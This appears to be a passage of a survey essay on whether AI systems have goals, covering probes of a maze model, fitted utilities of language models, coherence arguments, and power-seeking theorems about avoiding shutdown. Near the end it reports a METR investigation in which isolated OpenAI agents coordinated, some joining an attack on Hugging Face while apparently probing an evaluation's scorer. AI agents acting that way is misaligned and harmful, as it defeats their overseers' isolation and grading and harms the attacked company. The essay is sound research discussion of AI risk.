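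To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. One type of probe predicted what was in each square of the maze. A small neural network was about 70% accurate at this. On mazes of one size, it reached 76%, while a simpler linear probe reached only 39%. The decoded maps were blurry. On average, they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they showed walls poorly.

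About 58% of the model's mistakes in the real maze were optimal moves in the maze as the probe had decoded it. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures came from a faulty picture of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The opposite comparison makes this less convincing, because between 61% and 87% of the moves that looked like mistakes on the decoded map were optimal in the real maze, depending on its size. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did. Some of the apparent errors in the model's picture are therefore probably errors in the probe.

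Another type of probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activations from after the model's written reasoning, and 42% using activations from before it. With the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a path through a maze often continues in the same direction, but the activations clearly contain some information about later moves.

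The study did not show that these decoded plans cause the model's actions. The researchers took pairs of mazes that required different moves and copied activations from one run into the other. When they did this at one layer at a time, trying three layers, the move never changed in 456 attempts. When they replaced the activations at every layer at once, the move did change, but only if they did so at the text describing the maze or just before the answer. Replacing everything the network has computed from the description of a maze is much like showing it a different maze. The result confirms that the model uses the maze, which its behaviour had already shown, but not that the plan causes the move.

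The researchers leave the causal question open and suggest that the relevant information may be spread across many layers. For now, their result is weaker evidence of an internal goal than the experiment that redirected the mouse by editing its network, because a probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Similarly, an observer can extract a model of chess from a table that doesn't use one.

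### Utilities fitted to a model's answers

Another way to look for goals in a language model is to ask what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, then recorded how often the model chose each event.

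They then fitted a utility function of a kind that allows for inconsistency. Each event x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better event about 84% of the time.

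A good fit is informative here, unlike the fit of an indicator function, because the utility function has only 1,000 numbers with which to predict preferences between all 124,750 possible pairs of 500 events. Mazeika and colleagues also tested it on comparisons they had not used to fit it, and its predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. Random answers would make a quarter of all groups of three events circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were.

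The procedure averages over the order of the options, which can hide how much the order matters. Suppose one model chooses the parrot 70% of the time in either order. Another always chooses it when it comes first, and 40% of the time when it comes second. Both score 70%. A model that always answers "A" scores 50% on every pair, so it looks indifferent when it is only favouring a letter. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models are more consistent across variations of the same question, which makes this less of a worry for those models, but the fitted utilities alone can't show that consistency.

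A model's answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from many comparisons involving different numbers of people that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. They conclude that the comparisons uncover values that the model hides or doesn't notice. But someone could equally conclude that the model answers the two kinds of question differently and has no single value that explains both answers. It is harder to tell what the comparisons are testing, but that alone doesn't make them a better guide to the model's real view.

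Even perfectly consistent answers needn't express a goal. Suppose we ask a model which of two cities has more people. If it knows its geography, its answers will rank the cities consistently, a function with one number per city will predict them, and a probe will probably find something like population in its activations. None of this would show that the model wants cities to be large. Mazeika and colleagues found that linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from larger models' activations. This shows that the models represent how they will rate an event, but they may want the event or may only have learned how people usually rate it. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resemble each other more, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data.

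Some of their other tests found patterns that a simple list of ratings wouldn't produce. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. The models also tended to value situations according to where they were likely to lead, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

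This is good evidence that the ratings carry over from one kind of question to another. But the model only named a painting, and no painting was at risk. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own values had changed, but they say this does not show that present models actively resist such changes. To connect the ratings with a goal, an experimenter would have to let a model affect what happens. For example, the experimenter could give the model an ordinary task and also leave it a way, not mentioned in the instructions, to bring about an event it rates highly by doing the task less well. If the model took the opportunity, and stopped when the action no longer produced the event, its ratings would predict its actions as well as its answers.

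### Observations that could decide between the accounts

The useless key suggests a way to test whether looking inside a model improves predictions of what it will pursue. Two groups of researchers would predict in which of the next hundred runs the model would go for the key. Both would see the maze and the record of all earlier runs, but only one would also see the model's activations before its first move. If that group consistently predicted better, the model's internal state would contain information about what it was going to pursue that its past behaviour didn't.

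Researchers could run a stronger test by editing the model's representation of where its supposed goal is, so that it pointed to the key, and then blocking the direct route. If the model found a detour to the key in many different mazes, the edited representation would be working as a goal. If it only took one step towards the key and got stuck, the edit would have changed only an action.

Someone who holds a behavioural account can accept both tests, because they use the inside of the system to predict what it will do. The two accounts disagree only about cases like the chess program and its table, which behave identically. Even these differ in how easily they can be modified. If a programmer wants to change the rules so that pawns can move backwards, she can edit one line of the program that searches, and it will adjust its play in every position. She would have to rewrite a large part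 of the table by hand.

People on both sides would expect this result. On the internal account, it happens because only the program has a goal that is separate from its moves. On the behavioural account, both systems were trying to win until the programmer intervened, and one was easier to adapt. The two sides disagree only about how to use the word "goal", so no observation could settle the dispute. But however she uses the word, a developer who intends to keep training a system needs to know which kind it is.

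## Whether training supplies the missing structure, and what this means for AI risk

Many researchers expect training to give AI systems real goals. They reason that developers reward capable systems for results, so the systems will come to care about results. They also think nobody needs a definition that excludes the twitching robot, because nobody would train such a robot. Other researchers think this assumption needs argument more than any other. They often agree that advanced AI will probably have goals, but they want to know how much of the case for this rests on coherence and how much on guesses about how people will build AI.

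### Grace's case for a pressure towards goals

In her 2021 essay, Grace accepts that every policy maximises some utility function, but objects that this shows only what is possible. Coherence arguments could make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

She also argues that a system's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it really has, not just on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits it. In one of her examples, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. If the program really wants the user to have a good membership and to keep money, but weighs these inconsistently from one deal to the next, it is wasting money by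 its own standards and has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this series of deals.

This argument requires preferences to be more than a summary of behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying a conversation. The other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees.

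Grace describes three ways incoherence could lead to change: a system could revise its own preferences, its makers or its training could correct them, or more coherent systems could outcompete it. She expects such changes to leave a system much as it was but less conflicted. If a system doesn't mind whether it trades ten or fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire. It will also waste less effort, just as a company with one chief executive achieves more of its plan than a company that keeps switching between three with different plans. Grace therefore thinks coherence usually makes a system pursue its goals more forcefully, and would rarely turn it into a robot that just twitches.

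She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. People still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. A system that always values red balls more on Tuesdays has no internal reason to change, but an owner who had refused to pay 13 dollars for a ball might alter the system if it paid 15 because it was Tuesday. AI Impacts adds that a system will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, and can alter its own preferences. It must also respond to the loss by fixing the inconsistency. It might instead conclude that losing money is good, because the loss consists of exchanges it likes.

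### What it means for a real system to be coherent

Ngo replied that Grace had not explained what the internal preferences are. In a footnote, she suggests that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo said this again defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's construction still applies. He also said he didn't know what it meant to claim that a real system with weak goals has reason to become an expected utility maximiser, though he did not call the claim false.

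Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered with Ngo's own comparison to health points in video games. Suppose someone proved that doctors who decide rationally which patients to treat first must act as if each patient had a number of health points, and that similar injuries take away similar numbers of points. Kokotajlo thought this would greatly advance our understanding of health, even if the theorem took the idea of damage for granted. Ngo agreed that it could help doctors set priorities, and compared this to the use of utilities in economics, but he worried about people who design AI systems on the basis of such theorems.

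Grace's argument seems closer to setting priorities than to designing an organ, since it only predicts a trend. But to check the prediction, researchers would need to identify a system's preferences without assuming that they are coherent. They could start by using outcome devaluation to establish separately that a system wants money and that it wants a better gym membership, then see whether further training makes its trade-offs between the two more consistent.

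In the discussion with Shah, Grace distinguished two senses of having goals. A system weakly has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence might push a system from weak goals to strong ones, though he didn't know how strongly. His objection was to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. He could imagine a superintelligent expert system (a program that reasons from a store of knowledge) that didn't care about anything. He also questioned whether GPT-3, then a leading language model, cared about anything.

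### Yudkowsky's reply and Byrnes's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing on coherence Shah had criticised, replied in a comment on Shah's 2018 post. The comment mentions the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, so it and Steven Byrnes's answer date from the second half of 2026.

Yudkowsky argued that Shah's objection misses how coherence arguments apply in practice. A system that runs around in circles will score poorly in almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes. If training gives an agent a point for every cent it has left, the fruit trader scores three points fewer than an agent that keeps its apple. Someone could still say the trader has an infinitely strong preference for histories in which she trades in a circle, but Yudkowsky replied that training would remove that preference too. He thought evolution had given animals roughly consistent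 desires in the same way.

Byrnes answered that the argument has two parts:

1. The agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that someone has to supply.
2. If an agent cares about outcomes and is competent enough, it will do dangerous things such as acquire resources and resist interference.

As Byrnes understands Shah, an argument for AI risk must first give a reason to expect AI to care about outcomes. An agent might instead want to avoid all planning and act at random, and it could satisfy this desire perfectly without endangering anyone. Yudkowsky's comment gives the reason that people may train AI on outcomes. Byrnes accepts this argument as valid and adds that developers already do this when they reward a model for answers that a program can check. But this is a prediction about developers, and coherence theorems don't establish it. Byrnes strongly expects powerful AI to care almost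 exclusively about outcomes, but he still thinks this gap in the argument matters, because people trying to make AI safe might be able to use it.

Another participant objected that "coherence arguments" had always included arguments about training. Byrnes disagreed, and described a classroom of teenagers trading pretend shares who care about getting prices to show their favourite funny numbers but not about making money. He expected the class to leave many easy profits unclaimed. The objector replied that these traders would soon run out of money, and that anyone who traded consistently would then dominate the market.

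That reply is right about a market in which traders can go broke. But which traders survive depends on what the market rewards, and developers can reward other things. If they penalise a model for lying even when the lie produces a good result, training will give it preferences about how it gets results. Training also does little to remove a preference that doesn't reduce reward, such as a habit of turning left whenever two routes are equally short. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies best to wasteful behaviour on the tasks that developers grade.

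### What selection has produced elsewhere

Turner used evolution as an example of selection for an outcome that people don't pursue, and it offers a partial test. The 2023 essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* points out that fear, play, friendship and love probably developed because they helped animals survive and reproduce, yet people and other mammals value these things for their own sake. It calls this strong evidence that selection for one goal produces a collection of separate values. The essay doesn't reject all coherence arguments, because an animal with several values can still learn to avoid choices that leave it worse off by all of them.

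This doesn't count much against Yudkowsky's claim, because an animal that wants food, safety and company still cares about outcomes and rarely walks in circles for no reason.

Physical limits on size prevent anyone from building a system that responds arbitrarily to every possible input, but they don't rule out aimless behaviour. A table with an unrelated response to every possible series of 100 yes-or-no observations would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰, so nobody could build it. A researcher commenting on Shah's post concluded that people will only build systems with more structure than this. Shah replied that the twitching robot is easy to build, even though its behaviour is aimless.

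Another comment describes how selection for results could produce dangerous behaviour in a system with no goal of that kind. A chess program that searches through possible moves can use up a computer's memory, and the operating system may then shut down other programs to free some. Suppose the chess program happens to search very widely early in a game. If other programs are shut down as a result, the chess program has more memory for the rest of the game, evaluates positions better and wins more often. Training would then strengthen early wide searching, even though the chess program has no representation of the other programs. This is a thought experiment, and an engineer could prevent the behaviour by limiting the chess program's memory. But it suggests that safety researchers who look only for represented goals could miss some systems that take resources from others.

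### Kosoy's review

Kosoy reviewed Shah's post when forum readers were choosing the best posts of 2018. She agreed that coherence theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour, but thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky. On her reading, Yudkowsky claimed only that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility maximisation is the right way to model it. She added that this doesn't help much without further constraints, but helps more if the agent has what she calls an instrumental reward function. She concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions from which to study goal-directed agents.

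She also rejected the suggestion that people should try to make AI safe by building it without goals. Protecting the world from a dangerous AI might require long and complicated plans, and she considered the ability to make such plans goal-directed almost by definition. Shah replied that he no longer held the view she was criticising, if he ever had. He also now thought goal-directed systems were more likely than he had before, because reinforcement learning with large neural networks seemed to him a more likely route to very capable AI.

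They still disagreed about planning. Shah gave the example of Google Maps, which finds good plans for people to carry out but doesn't try to acquire resources. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works only within a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own, which would imply that resources are useful for almost anything. She added that if people blindly followed a plan they couldn't understand, they would become an extension of the system that made it.

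Kosoy is right that a system with a good enough model would know that resources are useful. But it could know this without wanting anything that resources would help it get, so her reply still depends on the first part of Byrnes's argument.

### How power-seeking depends on what utility is about

In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved results that seem to make the first part less important. In many MDPs, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. Roughly, they swapped a reward function's values between states in every possible way and asked which choice was best under most of the resulting functions. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that these results concern agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards for states.

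The restriction to states matters a great deal, as a small example shows. Suppose a robot can press its own off switch or stay on, and then has two steps left. If it is on, it chooses the kitchen, the garden or the attic at each step. If it is off, it stays off and its camera shows nothing. We give each possible outcome a random value, drawn independently from the same continuous range, so every outcome is equally likely to be the best.

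| What the utility function assigns values to | Outcomes if the robot switches off | Outcomes if it stays on | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Histories of observations | 1 | 9 | 9/10 |
| Histories of actions and observations | 9 | 9 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the model lets the robot choose one of three actions at each step even when it is off. These actions have no effect, but they produce nine different histories, as many as the robot can produce by staying on. A random utility function therefore favours neither staying on nor switching off. The same is true in any deterministic environment that offers the same number of actions at every step, because each first action leads to equally many histories. With ten steps left after the first choice, a random utility function over observation histories favours staying on by 59,049 to 1, while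 one over histories that include actions still favours neither choice.

Even this depends on the model's setup. If the robot stopped choosing actions once it was off, switching off would lead to only one history, and staying on would again be best nine times in ten. These numbers also assume that utilities are random, which nobody expects of a trained system. But they show that maximising expected utility doesn't by itself make power-seeking likely. That also requires a restriction on what utility is about, or an assumption about which histories count as different.

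The same choice affects how much harm a slightly wrong utility function can do. Shah imagined a function that gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others. If its designer mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe, the worst result is a stubbed toe. A mistake about a broad concept, such as leaving out whether people care that their experiences are real, is much more serious because the function could then be wrong about almost every future the system might bring about.

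### Tarsney's version and its limits

Tarsney wanted a more general result that doesn't assume rewards at each step. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. It maximises expected utility, expects its utilities to stay the same, and breaks ties at random. Its utility function over final outcomes is also random, subject to three conditions:

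- No outcome is more likely than another to receive a high value.
- No range of possible utility functions has zero probability.
- The chance that every outcome has the same value is zero.

Tarsney justifies the last condition by saying that a system with a constant utility function in effect has no goals and doesn't seem to be an agent. So he excludes indifference by assumption, as the economists who studied shoppers did.

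He defines power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

For example, a destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. If a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, surviving gives it at least as much power as being destroyed. But this holds only if outcomes leave out some facts about the agent. If "the robot no longer exists" is part of an outcome, the robot can't bring about that outcome by surviving and doing nothing. And if outcomes are whole histories, two different first choices never lead to the same outcome, so neither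 choice can make available everything the other does.

Tarsney also compares options after swapping the labels on outcomes, so a choice between three rooms can count as giving more power than a single different room. He proves that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more power in this sense as the other, and strictly more likely under a stronger condition. The two choices in the last row of the table differ only in their labels, so his result also implies that neither is more likely.

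In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are useful for a wide range of purposes but, according to Tarsney, doesn't think power-seeking is one of them. Gallow warns that some definitions make power automatically useful. For example, everyone has reason to want power if it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without sacrificing anything. Tarsney's definition avoids part of this problem because it doesn't mention the agent's own ends. Tarsney admits that his basic results are elementary, but thinks they are informative because they imply that an agent may take risks to gain power.

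Real choices usually involve gaining some abilities and losing others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can predict what a random agent will probably do in every case. Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent has two options:

- Remove any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each.
- Raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

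An agent that likes every outcome but one does best by removing the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 from the other option. An agent that likes only one outcome does best by making that outcome more likely, which gives it 1/2, compared with 1/3. An observer therefore needs to know whether most agents are easy or hard to please before predicting which option most of them will choose.

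This matters less for an agent that could bring about any outcome with near certainty, because that ability would help with almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be more informative if future AI systems have a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less informative if they have to compete in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and often means giving up other things the agent wants.

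Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power in itself. If an agent might have this dislike, no one can be certain that it will choose more power. But an observer who knows nothing about its preferences has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Developers may know more about a system they have trained. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will resemble random ones, and he leaves open how hard it will be to give them safe goals.

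### Evidence from trained models

There is little direct evidence on whether long-horizon reinforcement learning, which rewards the outcome of a long series of actions, makes models steer more consistently towards outcomes. A good test would compare copies of one model from before and after such training, using tasks that none of them had seen. Experimenters would change which actions led to the outcome, then check whether the trained copies adapted more often and made more consistent trade-offs than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Byrnes argue mainly from how training works and don't cite an experiment of this kind.

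The closest results don't isolate the effect of such training. Mazeika and colleagues linked more consistent preferences to model size, not to the length of training tasks. Everitt and colleagues' tests of effort left out models trained to reason at length. Xu and Rivera's taxi policies became less coherent by Wentworth's standard during training, but their task was far simpler.

Yudkowsky cites the Hugging Face attack as a case of AI systems pursuing outcomes effectively. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

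So much coordinated work would be hard to explain as a collection of unrelated habits. The incident is therefore good evidence that some trained systems can keep steering towards a result in conditions their developers didn't intend. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody ran the same evaluation on versions of the model without long-horizon training. It also doesn't show that the agents had consistent preferences across different tasks.

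### Where a definition should start

Researchers also disagree about how to choose a definition. Shah and Kokotajlo would start from the argument for AI risk and look for the property it depends on. Shimi would start from intuitions that people share about goals, as he and his colleagues did when they derived their five tests.

Shah tentatively suggested an example of the first approach. A reader had proposed that if part of an AI system is goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the parts that aren't. Shah wondered whether one could define goal-directed behaviour as the sort that tends to grow and outcompete other behaviour. This definition would help people worried about AI, because it picks out systems whose influence might spread. But it would make the reader's claim true by definition, much as Gallow's example makes power useful by definition. Researchers would still have to show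 that training produces such systems.

Starting from intuitions reduces the risk of building the conclusion into the definition, since people attribute goals to mice without thinking them dangerous. But a definition can match people's judgements about mice, thermostats and chess programs and still not identify the systems that would resist shutdown. The imagined chess program that takes other programs' memory might fail an intuitive test for having that goal, while a definition designed for the risk argument might include it.
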